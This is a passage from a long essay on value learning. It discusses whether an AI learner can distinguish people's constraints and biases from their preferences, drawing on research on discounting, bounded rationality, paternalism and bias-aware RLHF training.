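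Rules of thumb are easier to judge because their answers can often be checked against facts, such as a city's population or a bus's arrival time. The main difficulty is finding out what a rule is for. An investor might divide her money equally among assets to avoid being misled by chance patterns in past returns, or to save time. If she is avoiding chance patterns, a longer record of returns should affect whether she uses the rule, but higher stakes should not, because they don't give her more data. If she is saving time, higher stakes should matter and a longer record should not. To find out whether her rule is the best she can use, a researcher can teach her another one, as Consul and colleagues did with planning, and compare her results and the time she takes. If she does better in the same time, her original rule wasn't the best she could use. It may still have been the best she had come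 across, and whether that excuses her depends on how much effort it would have taken to look for another.

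## Can a learner tell a constraint from a preference by watching choices?

The researchers who ran mirror tasks or raised the stakes could change the choice people faced and see whether they responded. A value learner may have only a record of what someone chose, and the easiest way to use it is to fit a curve. Suppose it follows the bicycle seller through a year of sales and finds that a hyperbola with k = 0.2 per day predicts them well. A taste for quick money, a fear that buyers will vanish, poor foresight or clumsy arithmetic could each have produced that curve. A probability weighting curve is just as ambiguous.

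Putting the theory inside a more powerful model doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) combines a theory of limited foresight with neural networks. From records of 52 people steering a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway, the program learns one reward function, several policies that each add up that reward over a different number of steps, and a rule for which policies people follow in each situation. On new episodes, it predicted 65% of people's moves in the crossing task and 72% on the highway, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

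Measures based on the inferred planning depth also correlated with people's reports of their anxiety and impulsivity, so the depth probably reflects something real about them. But a driver who acts as if only the next three seconds matter may be unable to plan further ahead, may care mostly about those three seconds, or may think traffic is too unpredictable for a longer plan to be worthwhile. Kim and colleagues built the program to assume that the pattern comes from the driver's foresight.

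### Every goal fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed why a learner can't tell a constraint from a preference by watching choices alone. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, the process that turns the reward function into behaviour, biases included. Suppose the learner already knows what the seller would do in every possible situation. One conceivable planner produces her actual behaviour whatever reward function it is given. Paired with that planner, any reward function fits everything she does, even one on which she hates money, so her behaviour rules none of them out.

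The problem doesn't depend on that contrived planner. A competent seller who likes money will make the same sales as one who hates it but always does whatever is worst by her own standards, because maximising R is equivalent to minimising −R.

Scientists usually deal with far-fetched alternatives by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Turning R into −R and a maximiser into a minimiser barely lengthens the program, so the opposite goals are about as simple as the true ones.

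Some useless explanations are probably simpler than the true one. For example, an explanation can give the seller a reward of 1 for whatever she does and assume she always chooses the largest immediate reward. A program for it needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines. No correct explanation can be much shorter, because it must also be enough to reproduce her behaviour. An explanation that people would recognise as right has to contain more, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what she will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts what she will pay for wine by less.

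Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this last step is a conjecture and that the whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language. The problem of opposite goals remains even if the conjecture is false. The two conclude that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. It can't get these from observation. People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Asking the seller doesn't remove the need for such assumptions, because her answer is more behaviour to interpret. People's answers about their own values can also change with the order of the questions.

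The problem also appears in practice. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to learn both how simulated people planned and what they wanted. The simulated people moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some discounted future rewards hyperbolically, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some misjudged their chance of slipping onto the wrong square.

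When the researchers trained the network from scratch, it predicted 72% of the moves that perfect planners made on new grids, more than any other version. But someone who pursued the rewards it inferred would have earned only about 3% of the maximum. The researchers trained another version to imitate a perfect planner first, which built in the assumption that people are roughly competent. It predicted only 64% of those moves, but pursuing the rewards it inferred would have earned 86% of the maximum on average across all the simulated people. So a model can get better at predicting people's choices while learning almost nothing about what they want.

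Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed. The version that began from competence and learned people's biases did better than the same network with a fixed assumption that people are Boltzmann-rational (80%) or perfect (67%). However, the neural networks planned imprecisely. For people who discounted hyperbolically without random errors, an exact planner that wrongly assumed they were perfect earned about 96%, compared with 88% for the learned version. When those people also made random errors, the exact planner did much worse than the learned version. Shah and colleagues recommended a middle way between learning biases from data and building in those psychologists already know.

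### Television or a certificate

A learner that knows exactly how someone discounts avoids the general problem but still faces a narrower one, which Skalse and Abate identified. Suppose a woman spends her evenings either watching television or studying for a certificate that she would receive three weeks later. She discounts by 1/(1 + t), with t in weeks, so the certificate counts for a quarter of its value. She is also Boltzmann-rational apart from her discounting, so how often she picks each option depends only on the difference between their values to her. Two different sets of values then lead to the same behaviour:

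| Value of television | Value of certificate | Television's lead, as she discounts | Television's lead, discounting 10% a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | 12 − 10 = 2 | 12 − 29.2 = −17.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

She watches television equally often in both cases, however long the learner observes her, because television is worth 10 less and the certificate 40 less in the second row, and those reductions are equal under her own discounting. But a learner that plans for her with a constant discount rate should have her study in the first case and leave her alone in the second.

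Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen with any reward function. For each one, there is an environment where a second reward function leads to the same behaviour but has a different optimal plan under exponential discounting. They extend the result to nearly every environment with episodes of limited length, as long as the person and the planner weight the next step differently. The ambiguity causes trouble when the learner tries to be more consistent than the woman is. It would be harmless if the learner planned with her own discount function, since she would watch television in both cases.

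The theorems apply to one fixed environment, but a learner that sees the woman choose at several delays could tell the two cases apart. If the certificate took one week instead of three, she would study more often than not in the first case (20 against 12) and would still prefer television in the second. However, Skalse and Abate give the learner advantages that it wouldn't have in real life. It knows the right discount function, has unlimited data, and doesn't need to work out why she discounts as she does.

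Buying the gym membership fits all the readings, since the woman could prefer immediate rewards, fear that the gym might close, have poor foresight or have paid by mistake. Only someone who foresaw that she would quit would refuse to buy, and Skalse and Abate call such a person sophisticated.

Quitting is more informative because it rules out the possibility that the woman feared the gym might close and updated when it stayed open, unless she has had bad news about the gym. It doesn't rule out a taste for the present, a belief that she fails to update, or a slip. Exercising would have been ambiguous too, because Skalse and Abate also describe a resolute person, who sticks to her first plan although her preferences have changed, and she would exercise just as the updating woman does.

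### Assuming that people use their limits well

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest resource rationality as the missing assumption. A learner would assume that people make sensible use of limited time and memory, rather than rely on a list of known biases that may be incomplete. It would then consider strategies more plausible if they need less computation or a simpler picture of the problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that, unlike a preference for simple explanations, this "may avoid" the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found.

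Assuming that people make good use of their minds avoids part of the problem. The learner can rule out the opposite goals, because a person who had them would always be doing the worst thing by her own standards. It can also rule out a person who plans elaborately but wants nothing, because her effort would be wasted. But it can't rule out a seller who gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does, because she achieves her goal perfectly with little thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues notice a similar problem with utility functions, and suggest that people are unlikely to have goals that are very hard to compute. That doesn't help here, because this goal is no harder to compute than her behaviour. The learner also needs some idea of what people tend to want, and has to assume that they want much the same things across situations.

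Assuming resource rationality also doesn't let a learner tell a preference from a belief. A seller who wants cash tonight and a seller who doubts the second buyer may both be reasoning as well as anyone could.

Assuming that people are resource-rational can mislead the learner when they fall short of the best strategy they could use. If the woman at the recycling plant recalls five items purely out of habit, the learner may mistake her habit for a value and conclude that she minds errors more than she does. The Nairobi students gave wrong answers even when a month's income was at stake, which suggests that such cases are common.

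Armstrong and Mindermann thought it would be extremely difficult in practice to work out which biases are good uses of limited resources. They also thought the approach assumes that people's goals match evolution's. This second concern is fair when a theorist says that a strategy suited our ancestors, but it is weaker when people learned the strategy in pursuit of their own goals, as they did in Lieder's experiments.

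### Estimating someone's limits

Some researchers have built learners that work this way. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) point out that Boltzmann rationality ignores how hard the right option is to find. In their example, someone in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to reach, but goes to the blue one when the route to the orange star is harder to work out but not longer. Unlike random errors, a limit on how far she searches explains the difference.

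Their model assumes that she uses a search she can stop at any point and still have an answer. The learner simulates the search once, keeps the answer at every stopping point, and estimates which stopping points best explain her choices. In principle it estimates her rewards at the same time. They tested the model on three tasks, against rivals that vary something other than how long people think:

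| Task | Behaviour | Goal | Correct with inferred thinking time | Correct with rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Simulated agents | Inferred | 44% | 20% |
| Naming colours | People, 46,994 rounds | Inferred | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Chess | People, about 75,000 moves | Given | 44.2% | 43.8% |

In the mazes, the model recovered almost perfectly how far each of five simulated agents searched, but it predicted fewer than half of their moves. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to mistakes about the agents' rewards, though the agents also moved partly at random, which would limit any model's accuracy. If that explanation is right, the model inferred the agents' search depth more accurately than their rewards. Even these results came from ideal conditions, because the agents searched exactly as the model assumed.

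In the colour task, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a partner can pick it out. Someone who sees two purples might call the bluer one "blue" because "purple" would be ambiguous. The model estimates how many rounds of such reasoning people do, and it inferred none for the least successful pairs and some for better pairs. But a model that assumed no such reasoning was right 83.3% of the time, so the inferred differences hardly improve predictions.

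The chess results are the most informative about limits. The inferred search was longer for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time per move. A player presumably wants to win a fast game as much as a slow one, so the shorter search in fast games probably reflects a constraint. But the researchers built the goal of winning into the model, so the chess results don't test whether it could have inferred that goal.

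Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, estimated a limit on memory instead of thinking time. In their simulated task, a person starts in a corridor, can look into a room to see an object, and then has to go to whichever end of the corridor has the same object. At each step, she may forget each sighting with some fixed probability. With perfect memory, she looks once and walks to the correct end. If the probability is 40%, she looks several times before leaving, and at 70% she goes back to check again. If she forgets everything immediately, she doesn't look and picks an end at random.

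The learner considers many possible values for her rate of forgetting and, for each, many possibilities for what she remembers now. It gives more weight to those that best predict her next move. Its average error fell by 90% within 45 steps, and after 100 steps its estimate was off by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Along the way it sometimes couldn't distinguish forgetting rates of 40% and 60%, which can lead to similar moves.

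However, Zhu and colleagues gave the learner the layout, the reward and the exact way in which memories fade, and the simulated people followed that model. A real person who turned at random without looking might have no memory, or she might want to leave the corridor quickly. The learner didn't have to consider the second possibility because it had been given the simulated people's goal.

### People who are still learning

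A person may also choose badly because she hasn't yet found out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before she realises that she likes thrillers best. A value learner that assumes her early choices reflect her preferences will conclude that she has broad tastes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study what an observer can infer from the choices of a person who is improving, under two assumptions about how she improves. The weaker one is that her average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then recommend well by repeating her latest choice, with a total loss at most one unit greater than hers. But they prove that no method is guaranteed to learn how much she values each option. Once she watches only thrillers, an observer can't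 tell from her choices whether she finds comedies nearly as good or unbearable.

The stronger assumption is that she keeps making Boltzmann-style random errors even as her estimates of the options approach their true values. Because of these errors, an observer that knows how random they are can roughly estimate how much she values each option from how often she chooses it.

Both results depend on her choices improving. If she buys a gym membership every January and quits every February, repeating her latest choice will repeat the problem. The results also leave out discounting, so they don't cover people who learn what they like but still choose too impatiently.

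### Which choices move?

A learner can get further if it sees the same person choose under different conditions. Suppose it could change one thing at a time about the choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. The table shows what each kind of seller would do:

| Change | Wants cash for tonight | Doubts the buyer, but heeds evidence | Doubts the buyer whatever the evidence | Too busy to compare offers | Says yes on reflex |
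|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She no longer needs cash tonight | Waits | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| The buyer leaves the $110 with a friend of hers until tomorrow | $100 | Waits | Waits | $100 | $100 |
| She learns that he has kept every earlier appointment | $100 | Waits | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| She has a quiet day to decide | $100 | $100 | $100 | Waits | $100 |
| Someone compares the offers for her | $100 | $100 | $100 | Waits | May wait |
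| She can undo the sale an hour later | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Undoes it |

A friend holds the money because a deposit would also give her some cash for tonight, so a seller who wanted to go out might wait too, which would make it a poor test of her doubts. Changing the buyer's record tests whether her doubt follows the evidence, much as in the marshmallow experiment by Kidd and her colleagues.

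Giving people more time and giving them help usually have the same effect, but not always. As with the Nairobi students, a quiet day does little for someone who doesn't know how to compare two offers. If she changes her mind only when someone does the comparison for her, she lacked the method, not the time. In the corridor task, Zhu and colleagues let an assistant choose between reminding the person what they had seen and telling them where to go, which carried a larger penalty. It learned to give reminders to moderately forgetful people and instructions to those who would forget the reminder at once. The assistant already knew what everyone wanted, but the same two kinds of help could also reveal preferences to an assistant that didn't know them. Someone with no memory will follow a correct instruction, while someone who doesn't care about the reward will ignore it.

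The learner doesn't always have to run an experiment, because conditions often vary on their own. Chess players play both fast and slow games, and the seller will have busy days and quiet ones. But people partly choose their own conditions. The seller may leave her sales to the last minute when she needs the money, so her busy days are also the days when she wants cash. The learner should look for changes in conditions that are unrelated to her wishes, such as a buyer who happens to call during a meeting.

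Armstrong and Mindermann's result still holds, because the planner that returns the seller's behaviour whatever her goals would also return her response to every row of the table. To use the table, the learner has to assume that a quiet day or a friend's help doesn't change what she wants, and that she usually chooses better by her own standards when she has more time and information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar assumption when they propose giving more weight to choices made after longer thought. These assumptions are much weaker than supposing that all her mistakes are random or that she always makes the best use of her mind. They can still fail, since the extra information may come from a salesman and the extra time may let her talk herself into a worse choice.

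## Should a value learner respect these responses or correct them?

The woman at the recycling plant does best by recalling one similar item before she chooses a bin for each thing. Suppose a value learner has worked this out, and she lets it tell her which bin to use. If it copied her method, it would be wrong 42% of the time, as often as she is.

If the learner can recall things faster than she can, it would be a mistake to copy her by consulting one memory per item, even though one was the right number for her and the goal is the same. Suppose it searches the same memories, but each one takes 0.01 units of time instead of 1. It should then consult 25 memories per item, which makes it right 69% of the time and gives her 28% more right answers per hour. Even a hundred, which is more than it needs, would do better than one.

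In Lieder and Griffiths' formula, the best strategy maximises the expected value of the result minus a penalty for the thinking needed to reach it. The value of the result depends on what the person wants, but the penalty depends on who does the thinking. A learner should therefore keep her first term and replace the second with a penalty for its own thinking and for any time it takes from her, such as the seconds she needs to confirm its answers.

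The main argument for correcting people's shortcuts is that even a sensible shortcut can be improved, and a value learner on a fast computer could act roughly as the planner who improves it. Bernheim and colleagues note that a planner can also save effort by deciding for many people at once. The best blend of two funds reduced the investor's error by only 4%, which hardly justified an afternoon's work. A learner that did the same work once for 10,000 investors would spend less than two seconds on each.

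But Bernheim's planner knows what the person knows and exactly what she wants. A real learner has to guess at both.

### What the learner may be missing

The bicycle seller who takes $100 today may have noticed that the second buyer was vague about when he would come. She might not be able to explain why this bothered her, and his vagueness wouldn't appear in a record of her sales. A learner that treated her choice as a bias would discard the best evidence available about the buyer.

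Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, build a general argument on cases like this. The economist Friedrich Hayek objected to central planning because the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people, and much of it is hard to put into words. A factory owner has a rough sense of how far she can speed up production before morale suffers, but she couldn't write it down. Rizzo and Whitman think anyone who wants to correct other people's biases has the same problem. For example, someone whose diet allows dessert at weekends seems to keep breaking it if the observer doesn't know about that rule.

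A learner that corrects a bias also has to know its size and direction. In a study that Rizzo and Whitman cite, 29% of people were too impatient about money available immediately, relative to their choices about later dates, and 37% were too patient. A learner that made everyone a little more patient would worsen the second group's bias.

Biases can also cancel out. Suppose a course takes a student 30 units of effort now and is worth 100 later if she passes, and she has a 50% chance of passing. Its expected value is 50 − 30 = 20, so she should take it. If she gives later rewards half their weight, it looks worth 25 − 30 = −5. But if she also overestimates her chance of passing at 80%, it looks worth 40 − 30 = 10, and she enrols. A value learner that corrected only her overconfidence would lead her to skip a course she should take.

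Rizzo and Whitman direct most of these arguments at governments, which have to set one tax or one rule for everybody. A learner that has followed one person for years could fit its help to her, so their argument about differences between people applies less to it. Their argument about knowledge that people can't put into words applies just as strongly.

In other choices, such as dividing money between two funds after only ten years of returns, the simple rule predicts better. A faster computer wouldn't change that, because it doesn't supply more years of data.

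Finally, people don't always want to avoid effort. Someone who plays chess for fun doesn't want a program to find her moves. The Psychonomic Society's *You should read this article*, a summary of research on nudges, notes that thinking can be enjoyable and fulfilling. Rajagopalan (2021) argues that economists should study struggle and aspiration more carefully as part of rationality, and Rizzo and Whitman (2019), in *Escaping Paternalism*, complain that those who want to correct biases neglect experimentation and self-discovery. The student on the course may learn more about herself from failing it than from a prediction that she will fail.

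Rizzo and Whitman also argue that people who rely on outside control lose some of their self-control. They cite a 2007 study in which people who practised self-control for two weeks then showed more of it in an unrelated area. That evidence is weak, because psychologists have had trouble replicating related work on self-control. But someone who never has to plan her own week could plausibly get worse at planning.

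### Is there a rational person inside?

Economists judging people's welfare often treat inconsistencies in their choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what each person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. A value learner that removes biases before it estimates someone's goals does the same thing. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has described the psychology of this inner agent, and its rationality is simply assumed.

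Their examples are harder than the recycling plant example. In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Others, who had been given the mug and could sell it back, valued it at $7.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or cash, so it is hard to see a good reason for the difference. But that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

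In another study, workers chose a free snack, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, to be delivered a week later. Most were hungrier in the late afternoon, and those who chose then were more likely to pick something unhealthy, whatever time of day the snack would arrive. The time at which someone chooses is no reason to prefer a Mars bar a week later. But a worker who picks a Mars bar in the late afternoon, and would have picked an apple after lunch, has made no mistake of fact or reasoning that would show which one she should get.

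Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes. Energy suppliers sell the same electricity at different prices, and people who struggle with complicated tariffs often pay more than they need to. Price gives a ranking of these options that doesn't depend on anyone's perception. The recycling plant also has an independent standard, since each item has a right bin, so their criticism doesn't weaken the case for recalling 25 memories. It matters much more for choices about delay and risk.

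Critics of Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden have made two kinds of reply. The first distinguishes measuring welfare from steering people. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom they criticise, uses purified preferences to measure welfare but has serious reservations about nudging people towards them, and in *On the Econ within* (2016) they acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. This distinction is useful for a value learner too, since estimating that someone would be better off with the apple doesn't commit it to ordering one. The second reply, in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, is that purification doesn't need an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how she reasons.

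The second reply answers the psychological objection but doesn't determine what the mug is worth to her. Her attitudes would be consistent if she settled on either $3.12 or $7.12. Rizzo and Whitman make the same point about impatience. Someone who is patient about distant rewards and impatient about near ones could become consistent by adopting the patient discount rate, the impatient one or something in between. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to two principles, that a person's real preferences don't depend on context and that she is the authority on what she wants. A learner can't fully honour both principles when she gives different answers in different contexts.

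### How sure should the learner be?

Bernheim and colleagues think that overruling a free choice should require a high standard of proof. They base this on classical liberalism, which holds that overruling people is bad in itself, but comparing expected gains and losses also partly supports it. Suppose a correction gains a person g if the learner's diagnosis is right and loses her l if it is wrong. The correction is worth making only if the chance that the diagnosis is right exceeds l/(g + l). For example, if selling her bicycle tomorrow instead of today would gain her $10 if the diagnosis is right and lose her $40 if it is wrong, the learner should be more than 80% sure before delaying the sale. If it only tells her what it has found out about the buyer, the possible gain is still $10, but being wrong wastes only a dollar's worth of her time, so the threshold is about 9%.

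So the learner has options between copying a bias and overriding it. It can inform her or make a suggestion on fairly weak evidence, and require stronger evidence before acting against her stated choice. But if it reported every 9% suspicion, it would soon waste more of her time than it saved.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Rizzo and Whitman were answering, is more optimistic about stronger corrections. He thinks it might be possible to identify what informed and unbiased people choose and to base policy on that. Rizzo and Whitman reply that he keeps assuming the knowledge this would require. They seem right about taxes on goods such as petrol and sugar. But for some questions the learner can get that knowledge, for example by comparing price lists to find the cheapest energy tariff.

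Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take a middle position. They connect a person's preferences with "how we would act if we were more thoughtful, reflective, and informed". On this view, the learner should recall 25 memories, because the woman at the plant would do so if recalling were easy. It should also respect the seller's doubt if knowing the buyer better would confirm it. A person's actual choices remain evidence about what they want.

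This seems the most sensible of the three positions, but it has gaps. Thinking longer may never settle what a mug is worth. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this, and give the harder example of someone choosing between a democratic country where she may be very poor and a rich one without political freedom. She may find neither option better, yet not regard them as equal. People's values also change for reasons unrelated to information, for instance when they take up a new way of life or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. The later preferences aren't better informed than the earlier ones, so the rule doesn't determine which to follow.

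For these reasons, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general assistant should ultimately aim to live up to the ideal of a good assistant rather than to satisfy preferences, even informed ones. A good assistant admits when it doesn't know what someone wants and doesn't assume that her preferences in one setting hold in another. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the choice and stays neutral about the answer. This ideal is vague, but it avoids a mistake that a learner targeting informed preferences could easily make. Such a learner might simulate what she would want if she knew more, then act on the simulation. It is usually safer to give her the information and see what she does.

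### Hazards, probabilities and rules of thumb

When someone discounts a delayed reward because it may fall through, the learner should look up how often such rewards fall through, plan with that figure and tell the person what it is. The seller should wait for the $110 instead of taking $100 now only if the buyer's chance of returning is above 91%. If 97% of buyers who make an appointment keep it, waiting is worth $106.70 on average. If only 80% do, it is worth $88, and she was right to take the $100.

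The learner also has to avoid counting the same risk twice. Suppose a woman values money due in ten years at half its amount, only because she expects a hazard of about 10% a year and isn't sure of that rate. The learner finds that the real hazard is 1% a year, so the money has a 90% chance of arriving. If it multiplied that chance by her old discount of one half, it would value the money at 45% of its amount, when it should use 90%. If she accepts the 1% figure and still wants the money sooner, her remaining impatience isn't about the hazard, and the learner should presume it is her own preference. The learner should use the looked-up figure unless she knows something that the records leave out. For example, if the buyer who owes her the money sounded vague on the phone, an average over all buyers is a poor guide to whether that buyer will pay.

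When probabilities are involved, the learner should use the true number and explain it. The woman who turned down a sure $6 for a 5% chance of $100, because her sense of the probability was noisy, may only need to hear that the gamble pays $5 on average. If she still wants it, perhaps because she enjoys hoping, she should have it. The learner should not use her noisy estimate of 6.8% when it chooses for her, because she never meant to claim that the chance was higher than 5%.

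But the learner doesn't always know the true probability. If it compares 50 job offers using its own rough estimates of how likely each one is to work out, it faces the winner's curse and needs the kind of correction that Steiner and Stewart derived. It should calculate its own correction, because the size depends on the noise in its estimates, not hers.

When a person uses a rule of thumb, the learner should do the computation the person skipped, or avoid the need for it. If someone uses the football clue to guess which of two German cities is larger, the learner can look up the populations instead of finding a better way to weigh clues. The main exception is a prediction with little data behind it, as in the example of the two funds. There the learner should keep the simple rule, or give the data only the small weight that the best blend would. Another exception is a choice that someone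 wants to make herself, like the Sunday chess player's moves, and the easiest way for the learner to find out about it is to ask.

### Three ways to help someone who quits the gym

These rules depend on the diagnosis, and the woman who bought a gym membership and then went home shows how much. Exercising costs her 16 units today and brings benefits worth 30 in the next period. She went home because exercising seemed worth −1 to her. There are at least three ways to get that figure:

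- She gives the gym only an even chance of staying open, so she counts half of the benefits.
- She is patient and trusts the gym, but she can't picture the benefits clearly, and her best guess shrinks 30 to 15.
- She knows exactly what the benefits are and that they will come, but she gives everything later than today half its weight, which she didn't intend when she bought the membership.

One common remedy is a deposit. When she joins, she hands over 2 units, which she gets back if she exercises and loses on the spot if she goes home. At the gym, she would then compare −1 for exercising with −2 for leaving. She would exercise in all three cases, but the deposit is good for her in only some of them.

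| Why she quits | Help that fits | What the deposit would do |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks the gym may close | Check its lease and accounts, and tell her the real risk | Make her exercise even if she is right about the gym |
| She can't picture the benefits | Show her what similar members gained | Make her exercise before anyone knows whether it is worth it for her |
| The present tempts her | Offer her the deposit when she joins | Let her carry out her own plan |

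If she fears closure, exercising is worthwhile only if the gym's chance of staying open is above 16/30, or 53%. The learner might find that the gym has a long lease and a 95% chance of staying open. Exercising is then worth +12.5, and she will probably stay once she knows. If the learner instead finds that the owner has stopped paying the rent, she should go home, and nagging her to stay would be wrong and requiring a deposit would be worse.

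If she is giving in to present temptation, information about the lease or the benefits doesn't help, since she already knows both. When she joined, she valued the full plan at +1, so she would gladly have accepted the deposit, provided she foresaw the temptation. Rizzo and Whitman's objection applies again here, because the learner could also make her consistent by talking her out of joining. The learner can't be certain which would be better for her, but it can be fairly sure that paying and then quitting is worse than either, since she loses her fee and gets nothing for it.

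She may also have discovered that she hates exercise. If the burden on her is really 35 units, exercise is worth −5 even when she counts the benefits in full. The best help is then to cancel the membership before the next payment.

Economists have found the same difficulty in pension plans, where many workers stay with whatever contribution rate their employer sets as the default. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, asked what the default should be when nobody knows whether staying is a preference or a mistake. They found that the best policy depends on which it is. The planner should tend either to choose a default that as few people as possible will want to leave, or to push people to make an active choice. Identical records of behaviour could therefore lead to nearly opposite policies.

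### Building a bias into training

Developers of language models already have to decide what to do with human biases. After a model has learned to predict text, they tune it with feedback on answers. In offline tuning, the answers come from a fixed collection written by people or other models. In online tuning, the model produces new answers as it trains and a grader scores them, which usually gives better results but takes much more computation.

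Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, explain the advantage of online tuning with Tversky and Kahneman's probability weighting. For example, suppose a gamble has a 60% chance of paying $50 and a 20% chance of paying $100. People overweight the extreme $100 outcome, so they act as if the chances were 50% and 30%. Liu and colleagues suppose that people have a similarly distorted sense of which answers a model is likely to give. They prove that the closer the training answers are to this distorted distribution, the closer the training objective comes to the model's value as people perceive it. A model's own fresh answers are closer to that distribution than a fixed collection is.

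The standard online methods also use clipping, which limits how much an update can depend on a word whose probability has moved far from its probability in a reference copy of the model. Engineers introduced it to keep training stable. Liu and colleagues prove that clipping is a special case of sampling from the distorted distribution, so on their account the standard methods already contained a human bias.

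They then built the bias in on purpose, with two changes to existing training methods:

1. Every few steps, the program replaces the reference copy with the version of the model from one step earlier.
2. Before it computes anything else, the program clips each word's probability ratio. For the main experiments they kept the ratio between 0.22 and 4.48, so that words outside the range stop influencing the update.

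When the researchers tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions, the online versions of three methods won 1.3 to 1.6 times as many comparisons with a leading model as the offline versions did. With the two changes, the offline versions caught up, and one trained more than six times as fast as its online equivalent. On mathematical problems, where a program can check the answers, the researchers could collect new answers 1/64 as often and the model still got 59% of test problems right, the same as with constant collection. Poor data was still a problem, as the quarter of the data that the model found least probable at the start gave clearly worse results than the rest.

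These results show that the method is an efficient way to train, but they are weak evidence about human perception. Most of the gain came from refreshing the reference copy, while the weighting curve mainly motivates the clipping. In the instruction experiments, a reward model scored the answers and another AI model judged the comparisons, so neither stage involved a person's sense of probability. The method also worked for mathematics, where it doesn't matter how likely people think a correct answer is.

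Liu and colleagues state that they assume the curve Tversky and Kahneman measured for sums of money has the same shape for a model's answers, because nobody could measure people's distortions over tens of thousands of possible next words. The evidence on gambles makes this doubtful. Frydman and Jin found that the curve changes after 30 lotteries, and people have seen far more of a chatbot's answers than that. Also, if people overrate the chance of a brilliant or terrible answer because their sense of probability is noisy, a model tuned to their perception would be fitted to that noise. They would presumably prefer a model that is good to one that seems good because they misjudge how often it succeeds.

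### Ignoring feedback that looks biased

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, treat biased feedback as something to filter out. Their starting point is the usual Boltzmann assumption. If r(A) and r(B) are the values of two answers to a person, the chance that she picks A is

logistic(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, and β measures how reliably she picks the better answer. Most developers use one β for everyone and every question. Horter and colleagues give each choice its own:

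β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

D is a language model judge's estimate of the chance that a bias influenced the choice. θ is the value of D at which the program starts to discount a choice heavily, and k sets how sharply it does so. If k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. At the start of training, the first choice has about 55 times as much influence as the second.

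The judge looks at both the question and the answer the person picked. Suppose someone has to say whether a former student activist is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, which can't be more probable than the first. Someone who picks the first has avoided this error, so her answer counts in full.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke biases, using simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The model tuned with the ordinary fixed β learned the bias and gave the right answer only about 1.7% of the time. The model tuned with the varying β was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any tuning. When the annotators preferred the biased answer five times out of six, the model tuned with the varying β was still right 53.5%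 of the time.

The method's gains depend on how well its judge recognises each bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the model improved on the fixed-β version by over 80 percentage points. For the four kinds on which the judge did little better than chance, the model improved by one point at most. The researchers also gave the judge 20 labelled examples of each bias, reversed its verdicts for the kinds it consistently got backwards, and chose k and θ by how well the result separated right answers from biased ones. All three steps require questions with known answers.

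That makes the test similar to the energy tariffs, not the mug. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, and answer that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. But they also mention hyperbolic discounting as a bias that could distort feedback, and under the hazard models that pattern can be rational. A judge that penalized every impatient choice would penalize choices based on well-founded doubts, like the bicycle seller's, along with other people's lapses.

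Still, a low β is a mild form of correction. The program learns less from her choice and relies more on her other choices, rather than replacing it with the one it thinks she should have made. This is close to what Bernheim and colleagues do when they remove a suspect choice from the evidence about what people value. If the judge is wrong, the learner loses some information about her but can still recover it from her other choices, unless the judge is wrong about all of them in the same way.

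### Changing the task or teaching the person

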